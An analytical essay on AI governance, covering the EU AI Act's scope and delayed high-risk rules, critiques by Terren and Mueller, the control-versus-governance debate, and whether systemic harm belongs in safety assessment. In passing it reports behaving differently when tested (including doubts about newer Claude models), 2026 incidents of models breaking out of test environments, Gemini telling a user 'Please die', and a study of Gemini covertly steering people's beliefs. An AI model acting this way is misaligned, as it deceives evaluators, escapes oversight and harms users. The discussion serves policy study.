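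**General-purpose models.** Separate rules for the models behind chatbots have been in force since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce risks that could spread widely through society, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Its safety chapter focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they comply. This provision covers the widest harms of the seven, but all its duties fall on developers. They can assess hospital security or the public's resistance to manipulation, but can do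 little to change either.

### What the delay means

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The right to an explanation and the duty to monitor systems after sale formally took effect in August 2026, because the amending law did not postpone the chapter that contains them. But both concern high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Neither appears in the Commission's timeline among the rules now being enforced. A job applicant who demanded an explanation today would probably have to rely on other law.

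The Act also exempts high-risk systems that went on sale before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. After one lawful sale, a company can keep selling the same product, so ECNL expects developers to rush products to market. The exemption matters less for software that changes every few months, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But it covers deployers as well as developers, so an employer that buys an old, unchanged hiring tool in 2029 could escape all the duties of Article 26.

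### Terren's four missing features

In *Beyond Safe Models* (2025), Ludovic Terren, a systemic resilience researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues that the Act concentrates on models and neglects the settings where people use them. This general criticism is too strong, since Annex III and Article 26 are about use. Terren also lists four features of a setting that can make AI more or less dangerous: the deployer's incentives, readiness, accountability, and ability to deal with risks that emerge later. The specific criticisms on these four points vary in strength.

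Terren is right about incentives. No article of the Act requires deployers to disclose what they are trying to maximise, or authorities to examine it. Even the impact assessment covers the deployer's processes and not its targets. Purpose does matter where the Act bans a practice. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, it has prohibited deployers from using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban works because the purpose is itself the offence. An inspector would find it much harder to judge whether a company's wish to cut recruitment costs had made its hiring unsafe, and Terren does not explain how anyone would measure this.

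Readiness is an institution's ability to manage the risks, which depends on its staff, technology and legal safeguards. The Act does require competent overseers with adequate support, but it does not require anyone to check a deployer's readiness and approve it before it starts, as Arizona could have done by reviewing Uber's plan for inattentive operators.

On accountability, Terren criticises the Act for offering explanations of decisions but no clear right to challenge them. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, a person significantly affected by a decision can learn what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision, but the article provides no appeal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to contest the result. Article 85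 lets people report a breach of the Act to a supervisory authority, but it does not give them a way to reverse a rejection. Even a right of appeal is not sufficient, since parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had one.

The last criticism is that developers run the monitoring after sale, and that it focuses on technical compliance and serious incidents. Developers do run it, but the claim about its focus needs qualifying, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of fundamental rights law to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly". Discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore count even if the software worked as designed. A gradual change in how a whole profession recruits would still not count, because no single incident would trigger a report.

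### One hiring tool, two employers

Terren contrasts a multinational that has lawyers and auditors with a small recruitment platform that buys a ready-made tool, and objects that the Act puts both in the same risk class. To see how much this matters, suppose a multinational and a firm with 40 employees buy the same program for ranking CVs, the delayed rules apply, and the exemption for older products does not.

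The developer must give both customers the same things, including a checked product, instructions and a design that people can oversee. Both employers must assign a competent overseer, tell applicants about the program and explain decisions on request. Neither has to assess the program's impact on fundamental rights, because both are private employers, but a town council that bought it to hire a gardener would have to. The Act therefore separates employers by whether they serve the public, which is a weak indicator of how well prepared they are.

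Now suppose the program shortlists 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of equally qualified women.

| | Multinational | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in a year | 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 100 men, 100 women |
| Shortlisted | 2,000 men, 1,500 women | 20 men, 15 women |
| Women who miss the shortlist because of the fault | 500 | 5 |

The multinational's analysts could find the fault in an afternoon, since chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 500. The small firm has too little data to find it, because even if the program treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap of five or more about two times in five. Better training or a more conscientious overseer would not help.

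A developer that combined the results from a hundred such firms would have as much data as the multinational. So in this case monitoring by the developer, which Terren criticises, is the arrangement most likely to protect applicants to small firms, provided that customers send in their results. The July amendments make such monitoring harder for some kinds of bias. They let developers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but forbid them to pass it to anyone else, so a small firm could send the developer totals at most.

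The example also weakens the objection to the shared risk class. The multinational is better prepared, but if it fails to check for problems, it harms a hundred times as many people. The owner of a 40-person firm may also read every CV and have full authority to ignore the ranking, while a recruiter at the multinational may lack the time and authority to do the same. Easing the duties of large, well-equipped deployers would be a mistake. Supporting small ones makes more sense, and the Act provides some support through free guidance and templates.

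Terren's own example is a hiring system that marked applicants down for attending women's colleges, because it had learned from biased past decisions. The fault was in the model, so a developer could have found it before sale by changing the college names on a set of CVs and comparing the scores, without examining any employer.

### Other laws that govern the surroundings

The Act leaves existing EU law on data protection, employment, discrimination and product liability in place, so other laws cover part of what Terren finds missing from it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when a significant decision about them is fully automated, including the rights to have a person intervene and to contest the result. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, thinks the AI Act's right to an explanation may have limited effect alongside the equivalent right in the GDPR.

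An employer that puts a recruiter in charge of a program that ranks job applicants satisfies the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. But the hiring decision may then no longer count as fully automated, and the applicant may lose the right to contest it under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking might count as an automated decision if the recruiter nearly always follows it.

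The Digital Services Act covers Terren's other example, social media feeds that spread misinformation because they are designed to hold people's attention. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and to submit to audits. Since the July amendments, the Commission also enforces the AI Act against AI systems built into those platforms, starting from the risk assessments the platforms have already made. These rules are the closest EU law comes to supervising a deployer's incentives, but they apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

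National governments can add to these rules in some areas. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a clause that allows member states to give workers more protection when employers use AI. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the impact assessment is likewise a minimum that national authorities may exceed, whereas the duties on developers are the same across the EU so that products can circulate freely. On that reading, member states can tighten the rules for a system's surroundings but not those for the product itself.

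Because the job is spread across several laws, the person affected must work out which law applies and which authority is responsible. A national equality body that investigates a hiring tool must now request the documents through the market surveillance authority. EDRi lists this procedure among the safeguards that the July law weakened or complicated.

### Systems that are dangerous before anyone sells them

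Terren wants the law to cover more of what happens once AI is in use. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) that for advanced AI the law needs to start earlier. He was writing before the EU adopted the Act, about proposals in which a company builds a system, somebody tests it, and the result determines whether it goes on the market or back for more work.

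One of Korzekwa's two objections is that tests of a finished system do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. In an experiment on simulated evolution, a researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. The program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it, so they survived and reproduced quickly afterwards. In 2026, AISI had a similar doubt about the better behaviour of newer Claude models. This objection also supports Terren, because monitoring after sale matters more if tests before sale are unreliable.

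Korzekwa's other objection is that a capable system can do harm while its developer is still building or testing it, for example by getting into computers outside the test. A product-safety law prevents harm by keeping unsafe products off the market, which does not help if the harm happens before the product gets there. This danger was largely hypothetical when Korzekwa wrote, but it became real with the testing incidents of 2026, one of which involved a research model that Anthropic used only internally.

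The Act has a gap here because it excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. Tests in real-world conditions are an exception, but this hardly seems to fit Anthropic's hacking exercises, which the company had meant to be simulations. Other EU law still applies to the excluded work.

The rules for general-purpose models close part of the gap. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to assess severe risks during development as well as after release, but these duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. They appear not to cover a company that trains a powerful model purely for its own use outside Europe, even though that model could break out of a test as easily as one on sale.

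Korzekwa accepts that product-safety rules could be a useful part of a broader policy. They take effect early enough for a hiring tool, because the program cannot harm an applicant until an employer uses it. Duties on employers come too late for a model that can attack other people's computers, and only the developer is in a position to act. But a rule that applied from development onward would have to cover how the developer and its contractors set up their tests, as well as the model itself.

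## Whether "governance" promises control that nobody has

Critics of the EU's AI Act keep naming organisations that they think the law should also have covered, from private employers to companies that train a model only for their own use. Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* that a serious attempt to govern AI would have to keep expanding until it covered all of computing. Mueller would rather drop the idea of governing "AI" and write rules for particular uses of it.

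### The four elements of the digital ecosystem

Mueller describes what people call AI as a varied set of applications of machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In this account, all of them run on a worldwide "digital ecosystem" with four elements. Data are the text, images and records the software learns from. Computing power comes from chips and the machines that contain them. Networks connect the machines, and software includes both the models and the ordinary programs around them.

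Mueller traces primitive forms of AI back to the 1950s and uses three short case studies to argue that large machine learning applications have run on the internet ever since it took off, raising the same worries people now have about chatbots. An earlier version of the paper, Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), concludes that AI governance "is just digital governance". This is fair for privacy or disinformation, but a familiar problem can also get much worse. For example, automated tools for finding software flaws are old, yet Mythos Preview found flaws that they had missed.

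Mueller then maps five recent proposals to govern AI onto the four elements and concludes that authority over AI's capabilities requires control of all four, so governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing". The table illustrates the method with five kinds of measure and does not reproduce Mueller's list.

| Measure | Main element | Who or what escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide pause in training advanced models | Computing power, software | States that refuse to join |
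| Export controls on advanced chips | Computing power | Countries that learn to make their own |
| Duties on cloud companies | Computing power, networks | Developers with their own machines |
| Safety rules for models, such as SB 1047 | Software | Copies of models already published |
| National claims over locally generated data | Data | Data already copied abroad |

The third row is based on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that companies renting out computing power keep records, verify what their customers are doing and act against those who break the rules.

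No measure in the table covers all four elements. The case for "total control" is that governments would have to keep adding measures as developers get around the existing ones. Suppose a government bans the sale of advanced chips to a rival country. A developer there rents chips abroad over the internet, so the government makes cloud companies identify their customers. Then somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. To keep the developer from getting them, the government would have to police downloads, which means controlling networks and software. The developer could also train a model on another model's answers, so the government would have to control data too. Each new rule reasonably fixes a gap in the last one, but together they cover the whole ecosystem.

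Mueller makes a similar argument against a worldwide pause in AI development. The Internet Governance Project, which he directs, quotes it at length in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). Anthropic had just said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development. Mueller argues that every government and every computing firm would have to take part. Governments would not trust one another enough to stop or to let foreign inspectors examine their most advanced systems, and each would gain by cheating. Even if inspectors caught the cheats, nobody could force a large state to comply. An effective pause would require systematic surveillance of computing around the world.

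Anthropic responded by promising research on the systems that a credible pause would need, such as ways to verify it. The project replied that it had once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and that getting rival states to commit had been harder than working out what to do.

### Leaky controls

A government that must never fail cannot rely on a control that sometimes fails, so it needs total control. Most governments settle for less. Speed limits reduce deaths even though many drivers break them, and a measure that holds back a dangerous capability for six months can be worth having, which was an assumption behind the case for Project Glasswing.

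Controlling one element may also give leverage over the others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while advanced chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Governments can count chips and block their sale. The paper adds that governing computing power is only part of governing AI.

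This leverage may not last. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits American export controls with holding back China's AI industry, but expects further controls to strengthen the incentive to build a separate supply of chips, which would make the controls ineffective. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in hacking tests suggest that America's lead was short, however much the controls contributed to it.

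### Agreement about causes, disagreement about governing

Mueller accepts the first of the three claims that people conflate in this debate, that a system's surroundings help cause the harm. At Mueller's own workshop in 2024, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that safety is not a property of the model. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Governance Workshop Summary* (2024) reports this with evident approval. Mueller also partly accepts the assessment claim, since the 2024 paper calls for "systemic awareness of nearly all manifestations of computing".

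Mueller disagrees with the wide view on the governance claim, because no state has authority over the whole ecosystem and restricting all of it would damage free expression, competition and people's freedom to try new uses of computers. Someone can therefore believe that everything around a model matters and still conclude that nobody should try to govern it all.

However, Mueller's environment consists of chips, cables, data and code. It does not include the nurses at Duke, Uber's supervisors or the judges of the Dutch Council of State. Giving benefit claimants a faster appeal requires no control over computing, so the "total control" argument does not apply to that proposal. The argument applies most strongly to attempts to stop dangerous models from being built or spreading, and many of those come from people who hold the narrow view. They focus only on the model, but preventing anyone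 from having it would require more sweeping powers than anything Chen and Metcalf ask for.

### Rules for applications

Under Mueller's alternative, regulators would govern specific applications of machine learning. Bank regulators would oversee credit scoring and transport regulators would oversee driverless cars, much as they already oversee loans and brakes. Mueller expects this to be freer, less centralised and more effective. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses partly follows this approach, though it is part of a statute about AI in general.

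This works for harms that occur when an identifiable organisation uses a program for an identifiable purpose, such as the Tempe crash and the Dutch scandal. It works badly against a fraudster with a downloaded model, who will ignore the rules for every application. It also barely applies to the hacking tests of 2026, where one of the models was for internal research at Anthropic and had no application yet.

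How much those gaps matter depends on how dangerous one thinks advanced models could become. Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* attributes fears about artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities across the board, to three connected fallacies. If those fears are groundless, severe restrictions on computing are out of proportion to the problem. But models did not need to be all-powerful to break into real companies in 2026, so someone who rejects every story about human extinction could still want somebody to inspect a developer's test environment.

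Mueller is not against governance in general, either. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, Mueller defended ICANN, the non-profit corporation that has run the internet's domain name system since 1998. The US government chose not to regulate domain names itself and let the people who ran and used the internet form an institution, though it kept the final say until 2016. ICANN resisted accountability for years, and abolished its board elections after critics won seats. The US government eventually made reform of ICANN's bylaws a condition of giving up the final say.

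ICANN shows that an institution outside the state can govern a worldwide technology, but it has leverage over everyone because it keeps the list of names that computers everywhere need to share, and AI has no comparable list. It also took a government to make ICANN more accountable. Mueller admits not knowing where firm rules for today's digital technology will come from, and does not expect them from single states, from agreements between states, or from private bodies alone.

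### Whether anyone steers technology

David Collingridge described an older difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they find out, so many people and other machines depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

*Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, sets out two responses. The first is to anticipate a technology's likely effects by studying them during design and consulting the people it will affect. The second is to delay society's dependence on the technology and treat its introduction as an experiment from which people learn. Staged release of a model follows the second approach, but publishing the model's weights rules it out because nobody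 can recall them. On this view, the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules has a drawback, because employers will spend the extra 16 months arranging their recruitment around tools that the Act may then exempt as older products.

If Mueller is right that AI is the latest use of a digital ecosystem that has been growing for seventy years, then the chips, networks and data flows are already entrenched, and only the new applications are still easy to change. The dilemma therefore favours Mueller's rules for applications, provided that regulators write them soon.

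Van de Poel contrasts three views of how technology and society relate. Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger treated technology as a force that develops by its own laws and determines what society becomes. Later philosophers answered that people make technology and can design their values into it. Van de Poel finds this too confident and sees most promise in a third view, in which technology and society shape each other. Technology is hard to steer partly for social reasons, such as the money already invested in it and the power of those who profit from it. It also has effects that nobody foresaw, and people's values can change along with it. So a regulator who tries to align AI with society's values is working with values that AI is helping to change.

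The engineer Edward Lee goes further in *Are We Losing Control?* and answers the title's question with "no", arguing that people never had control. Lee calls the belief that technology results from deliberate design "digital creationism". After 40 years of writing software, Lee thinks programmers are more like a source of mutations in an evolutionary process. Their tools and earlier programs shape what they write, and users determine what survives. Lee borrows the French philosopher Alain's remark that one could say the sea designs Breton fishing boats, because builders copy the boats that come back.

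That is a good description of how fishing boats improved, but it doesn't justify relying on the sea to eliminate unsafe ships. A ship can return despite unsafe practices, as the sister ship of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* did after crossing with her bow doors open. Lee's point about technology as a whole also doesn't apply to each part of it. Nobody steers the development of the car, but Uber decided that its test car would wait a second before braking, and it changed that decision within nine months of the crash.

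Lee thinks that control is impossible but that regulation can still nudge the process through incentives and penalties. Because technology and culture form a feedback loop, a nudge may work anywhere in it, including on users. Lee suspects that privacy laws have failed because they address only companies, while people keep using apps they know will misuse their data. The essay offers no figures for this, but its argument still supports a wide scope for governance.

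### The opposite complaint

Mueller fears that people who promise to govern AI will claim too much power, whereas Adele Wang, who advises executives, fears in *AI "Governance" Might Be the Wrong Word* that they will get too little. Wang observes that companies associate "governance" with committees, policy documents and checklists. They hand the work to the legal or compliance department, and nobody asks who has the authority to stop a project.

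Her example is a financial company with about 800 employees that has used a program to screen job applicants for 18 months. An audit finds that the program disproportionately rejects people over 40, using clues such as graduation year. The chief AI officer recommends suspending it. The head of personnel likes the faster hiring, the finance chief first wants an estimate of the legal risk, and the chief executive needs staff for a product launch. All three outrank the AI officer, so the company commissions a review and keeps the program running. Someone has found the danger, as several officials did in the Dutch scandal, but lacks the authority to act on it. A better framework would have helped if the problem had been that no policy required an audit.

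Wang would give real power over decisions about AI to one person rather than a committee. Experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues lend this some support, since naming one safety lead worked better than making every agent responsible. Wang's argument about vocabulary is less convincing, because companies have strong reasons not to create an official who can overrule the finance chief, whatever the job is called. Wang suggests "AI Authority" but then says that "Fred" would do, which partly concedes the point.

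### What the words mean to people who use them

Writers can use "governance" without promising total control, and political scientists took up the word partly to describe situations in which nobody is in command. R. A. W. Rhodes, in *The New Governance* (1996), found at least six meanings in use and chose to apply the word to self-organising networks of organisations, which a government can steer only indirectly and imperfectly. Gerry Stoker, in *Governance as Theory* (1998), stressed the ability to get things done without relying on a government's power to command. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise defines AI governance as the norms, institutions and policies that can influence AI's path for the better. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue for keeping international AI governance distributed over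 many bodies instead of consolidating it.

Stoker also saw a danger in the looser meaning. When responsibilities blur, people can avoid blame or pass it to a scapegoat. Critics make the same complaint about the wide view, and it applies to steering by networks at least as much as to command.

In *Responsible governance of generative AI* (2025), Marijn Janssen treats generative AI in organisations as part of a complex adaptive system, in which people, policies, data and software keep adjusting to one another and produce behaviour that nobody planned. Because no single body can govern the whole system, Janssen distinguishes control, in which a manager commands employees as an operator would a machine, from governance, which guides people whose behaviour stays partly unpredictable. A few simple principles may be enough, such as requiring an organisation to evaluate the effects on society before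 release and decide in advance who is accountable for the whole system.

The second principle is hard to reconcile with the claim that no one can govern the whole. Janssen's answer is for the parties to work together and be jointly accountable. At Tempe, that could have meant holding Uber, Volvo, Arizona and Vasquez jointly accountable for the car, even though only Uber could reprogram it.

System safety engineers use "control" almost as loosely as Rhodes uses "governance". In STAMP, even shared values and professional habits count as controls if they keep behaviour within safe limits. Janssen would say that a hospital's safety culture guides its nurses, and Leveson would say that it controls them, but they could still agree on every measure the hospital should take.

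Leveson's usage does, however, require a controller to meet four conditions. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, it must have a goal, some way to affect the process, a model of how the process works and some way to observe its state. A body that fails one of these conditions doesn't control anything, even in the loose sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI spread over many machines and organisations, where the thing to control may be a whole network of models, software, institutions and people. The network's operators can isolate parts of it, monitor it and coordinate a shutdown, so being distributed does not in itself make it uncontrollable. But they have to judge those measures by their effect on the whole process, including anything that would keep running after one part was switched off.

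### Fifty hospitals and one regulator

If the dispute is only about words, a regulator should do the same things whichever meaning of "governance" it adopts. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same sepsis program, and in 10 of them nobody is assigned to answer the alarms. Staff at each of those 10 miss 10 correct alarms a month, or 1,200 a year across the 10 hospitals. The table compares four regulators, using invented delays.

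| What the regulator does | When the alarms get answered | Missed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Commands: prescribes one staffing plan for all 50 | In all ten hospitals after six months | 600 |
| Steers: publishes advice and pays for training | In five hospitals after three months | 750 |
| Sets a limit with feedback: every alarm answered in 15 minutes, monthly reports, power to suspend the program | In all ten after three months | 300 |
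| Restricts chips, data or models | Never | 1,200 |

The order of the first three depends on the delays, and a quick command would work better than slow reporting. A single staffing plan would also make 40 hospitals change arrangements that already worked, and the regulator could misjudge who does the work, as the designers of Sepsis Watch did. But in a monthly report, a hospital can list a nurse as responsible for a screen that the nurse never looks at.

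With the same powers, the third regulator could call its work control, guidance, governance or stewardship, and staff would still miss 300 alarms. To that extent the dispute is only about words. The choice of word matters, though, when a legislature uses it to decide which powers to grant. Lawmakers persuaded that AI can be guided but not controlled might fund the training and leave out the power to suspend, and in this example staff would then miss 450 more alarms.

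Mueller has no reason to object to the third regulator. It governs one application, has authority over 50 known hospitals and doesn't need control over the world's chips. It also does what supporters of the wide view want, because it considers the people who respond to the program as well as the program itself. Both sides could support the same regulation for harms like this one.

A regulator cannot, however, control a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a criminal's computer. It has a goal and perhaps a fair idea of how the attack would go, but it fails two of Leveson's conditions because it cannot see the computer or switch off the model. Police may catch the criminal later and power companies can repair their software, but a law that promised to govern how people use downloaded models would promise control that nobody has.

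### Other words

Policy Horizons Canada's *Technology*, a Canadian government brief on whether anyone can govern technology, says instead that technology "can be guided". Policy guides technology, but technology also changes what people want from policy. At Mueller's workshop, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford University proposed "guardrails", meaning nudges built into infrastructure, as a softer alternative to orders from above. The Internet Governance Project's summary notes that nobody said much about where the guardrails would come from or who would put them in place.

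"Stewardship" suggests care for something that the steward does not own or fully control, which suits a technology that nobody controls alone. But the word does not specify what a steward may forbid. Uber's managers could have called themselves stewards of their test cars in 2017 without reviewing any more of the footage.

"Resilience" is a more informative term, and in cybersecurity it describes much of what defenders can do once a capability has spread. But it names a result that someone still has to produce, for example by paying the volunteers who write software patches. It is also a poor guide when the first harm is irreversible, as when a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

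"Governance" is no more precise than these, but it does lead readers to ask who governs, what they govern, and with which powers. Adele Wang's AI officer could have answered the first two questions.

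## A proposal to keep harm to society out of safety assessment

Anyone who assesses safety has to decide which harms to look for, as well as how far from the model to look. A regulator studying the sepsis program in 50 hospitals might count only deaths, or might also count exhausted nurses and a loss of public trust in medicine. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a paper by ten researchers at the University of York, proposes extending AI safety from physical harm to psychological harm, but not to systemic harm, which spreads beyond individuals to communities and institutions. Its examples of systemic harm include racial bias in access to healthcare, misinformation and the erosion of democratic norms.

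This proposal differs from the narrow view because it restricts only which outcomes assessors consider. Fearnley and colleagues think nobody can judge an AI system from its data or model alone, and they want assessors to examine its users and surroundings as well.

The proposal starts from the usual definition in safety engineering, that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For decades, harm meant death, injury or property damage, and engineers later added environmental damage.

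### Too many harms and too few methods

One argument for the limit is that covering systemic harm would overextend safety engineering. Fearnley and colleagues also fear that the word "safety" would lose its meaning. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the governments' declaration had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti similarly argued that few people would ask the US agency that protects workers from physical harm to also prevent discrimination and find new jobs for laid-off workers.

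They also argue that existing methods cannot identify, analyse and evaluate such risks. Systemic harms develop slowly and indirectly, and they depend on political decisions, culture and the economy as well as on the AI system.

Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram to show that psychological harm is more manageable. The analyst writes an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds measures that would prevent the event or limit the damage. In their example, the event is a chatbot producing toxic content. Too little monitoring by developers may cause it, and more adversarial testing could help prevent it. The consequences are major and minor psychological harms, and limiting how much people use the chatbot might reduce them.

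This kind of assessment needs a defined event, a likelihood, a severity and someone able to act. The table compares an abusive reply with political polarisation, which is closely related to the democratic harms on their list.

| What the assessor needs | Abusive chatbot reply | Political polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| A defined event | The chatbot tells a user to die | A trend over years, with no clear start |
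| A likelihood | Abusive replies per million conversations | Unknown, since nobody can observe the same country without the chatbot |
| A severity | From brief upset to a mental health crisis | Disputed, since some sharp disagreement is healthy |
| Someone able to act | The developer | Parties, media companies, voters and many developers, each with a small share |

The abusive reply is a real case. Google's Gemini told a user "Please die" in response to a question about households headed by grandparents.

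Suppose a country becomes more polarised in the two years after a popular chatbot arrives. Comparing users with non-users won't show how much the chatbot contributed, because the two groups differ in age and education, and users also influence the non-users they talk to. A randomised trial avoids the differences in age and education but has to be very large to detect a small effect. If the chatbot shifts views by half a point on a 100-point scale, and views have a standard deviation of 25 points, each of two groups needs about 2 × 7.85 × 25² ÷ 0.5², or 39,000 people, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Measuring views before and after would reduce the number, but the trial still wouldn't capture the effect of millions of people influencing one another for years.

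The objection is convincing for polarisation, which nobody can test a chatbot for, but "systemic harm" also covers problems that are much easier to assess. Fearnley and colleagues count algorithmic discrimination as systemic, yet an employer can compare how often a hiring tool shortlists equally qualified men and women. Anyone with access to the Dutch tax authority's scorecards could have found the nationality indicator. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) applies system safety to such cases by looking for observable attributes of a system that have moved outside acceptable limits. Part of the harm to democracy can be assessed this way too, since anyone can test whether a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date.

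### The social media precedent

The proposal to include psychological harm draws on the regulation of social media. Fearnley and colleagues cite studies linking social media to depression, addiction and disordered eating, especially among young people. Governments responded by changing what online safety meant. Section 234 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". American states enacted at least 50 bills to protect children online, and in 2024 Australia's parliament banned children under 16 from social media.

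The precedent supports adding psychological harm to safety assessment, but it doesn't support leaving out harm to society. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to society.

Zeelenberg and Kogler (2025), in *A note on psychological harm as a policy instrument*, argue that psychological harm is hard to assess objectively, which leaves room for fraud, and so hard to predict in other people that preventing it is virtually impossible. Fearnley and colleagues define it broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including frustration and sadness. They reply that a system may cause some distress and still be safe if the risk is acceptable. That is reasonable, but the main task is then to decide how much distress is acceptable, and their bow-tie diagram includes no likelihoods or severities to inform that decision.

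But "virtually impossible" is too pessimistic. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) turned 18 documented cases of harm into simulated conversations that progress from early warning signs to an acute crisis, and found weaknesses in all four language models it tested. Developers can run such tests before release. The tests show how a model responds to a person in trouble, but not how often real users come to harm.

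Some psychological harms have no defined event either. Fearnley and colleagues mention Dora, an automated assistant that talks to NHS patients by telephone. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out faster, even if every call goes well. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue for separate safety frameworks for emotional harms because many of them build up gradually or affect relationships. Classifying a harm as psychological or systemic therefore does not show whether assessors can measure it.

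### How the concept of safety has crept

Two of the York researchers later examined how the meaning of "safety" has changed. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas connected with harm. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child. Its meaning widened vertically to cover milder acts, such as unrepeated ones, and horizontally to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet.

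Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of creep in AI safety. Their baseline is safety science, which deals with human health, property and the environment. The meaning of safety has since expanded vertically to include emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin civilisation. By this account, the proposal in *Risk of What?* is an example of vertical creep, and concentrating AI safety on existential risk also departs from the original meaning.

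The second classification is debatable, since extinction is physical harm. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency. They cite examples from papers, institutes and laws, which show that the wider meanings exist but not how common they have become. The baseline is also less fixed than it looks, because *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, by Habli, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI and does not specify what counts as harm.

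Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the creep in the meaning of "safety" is progress. It encourages assessors to consider how risks interact, and it makes developers state which harms they have considered when they argue that a system is safe. But it has also divided researchers, and it may help companies present ordinary model improvements as advances in safety. Fearnley and Habli conclude that a concept covering everything would be useless in practice and a very narrow one would miss real harms, so people should say which meaning they are using.

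### Keeping attention on catastrophes

OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping its list short. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for handling its models' most dangerous abilities, covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set the threshold this high so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". It tracks an ability closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their own institutions, might be impossible to remedy but probably would not count as measurable.

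The concern is sensible because a safety team has limited time, and a committee with forty risks on its agenda may skim the worst one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework led the company to announce in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model. But OpenAI gives no evidence that a longer list would have weakened that work. Psychologists who study distressed users would rarely be testing for bioweapons otherwise. The company also says that other parts of its safety work deal with less severe harms.

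A short list of harms can also leave out too much. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety engineers increasingly include some psychological harm, while some definitions of hazard for the most advanced models omit the psychological effects of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them.

### Harms that are hard to measure

A harm can be large even if it is hard to measure. Pollution also builds up slowly from many sources, and safety engineers learned to include it in their assessments by working with specialists. Fearnley and colleagues cite this success as a model for psychological harm, and it could equally be a model for some systemic harms.

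Research on manipulation shows how much measurement can achieve. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one answer. Others read cards slanted towards one answer. The researchers recorded how participants' beliefs changed and whether they would then commit themselves or their money.

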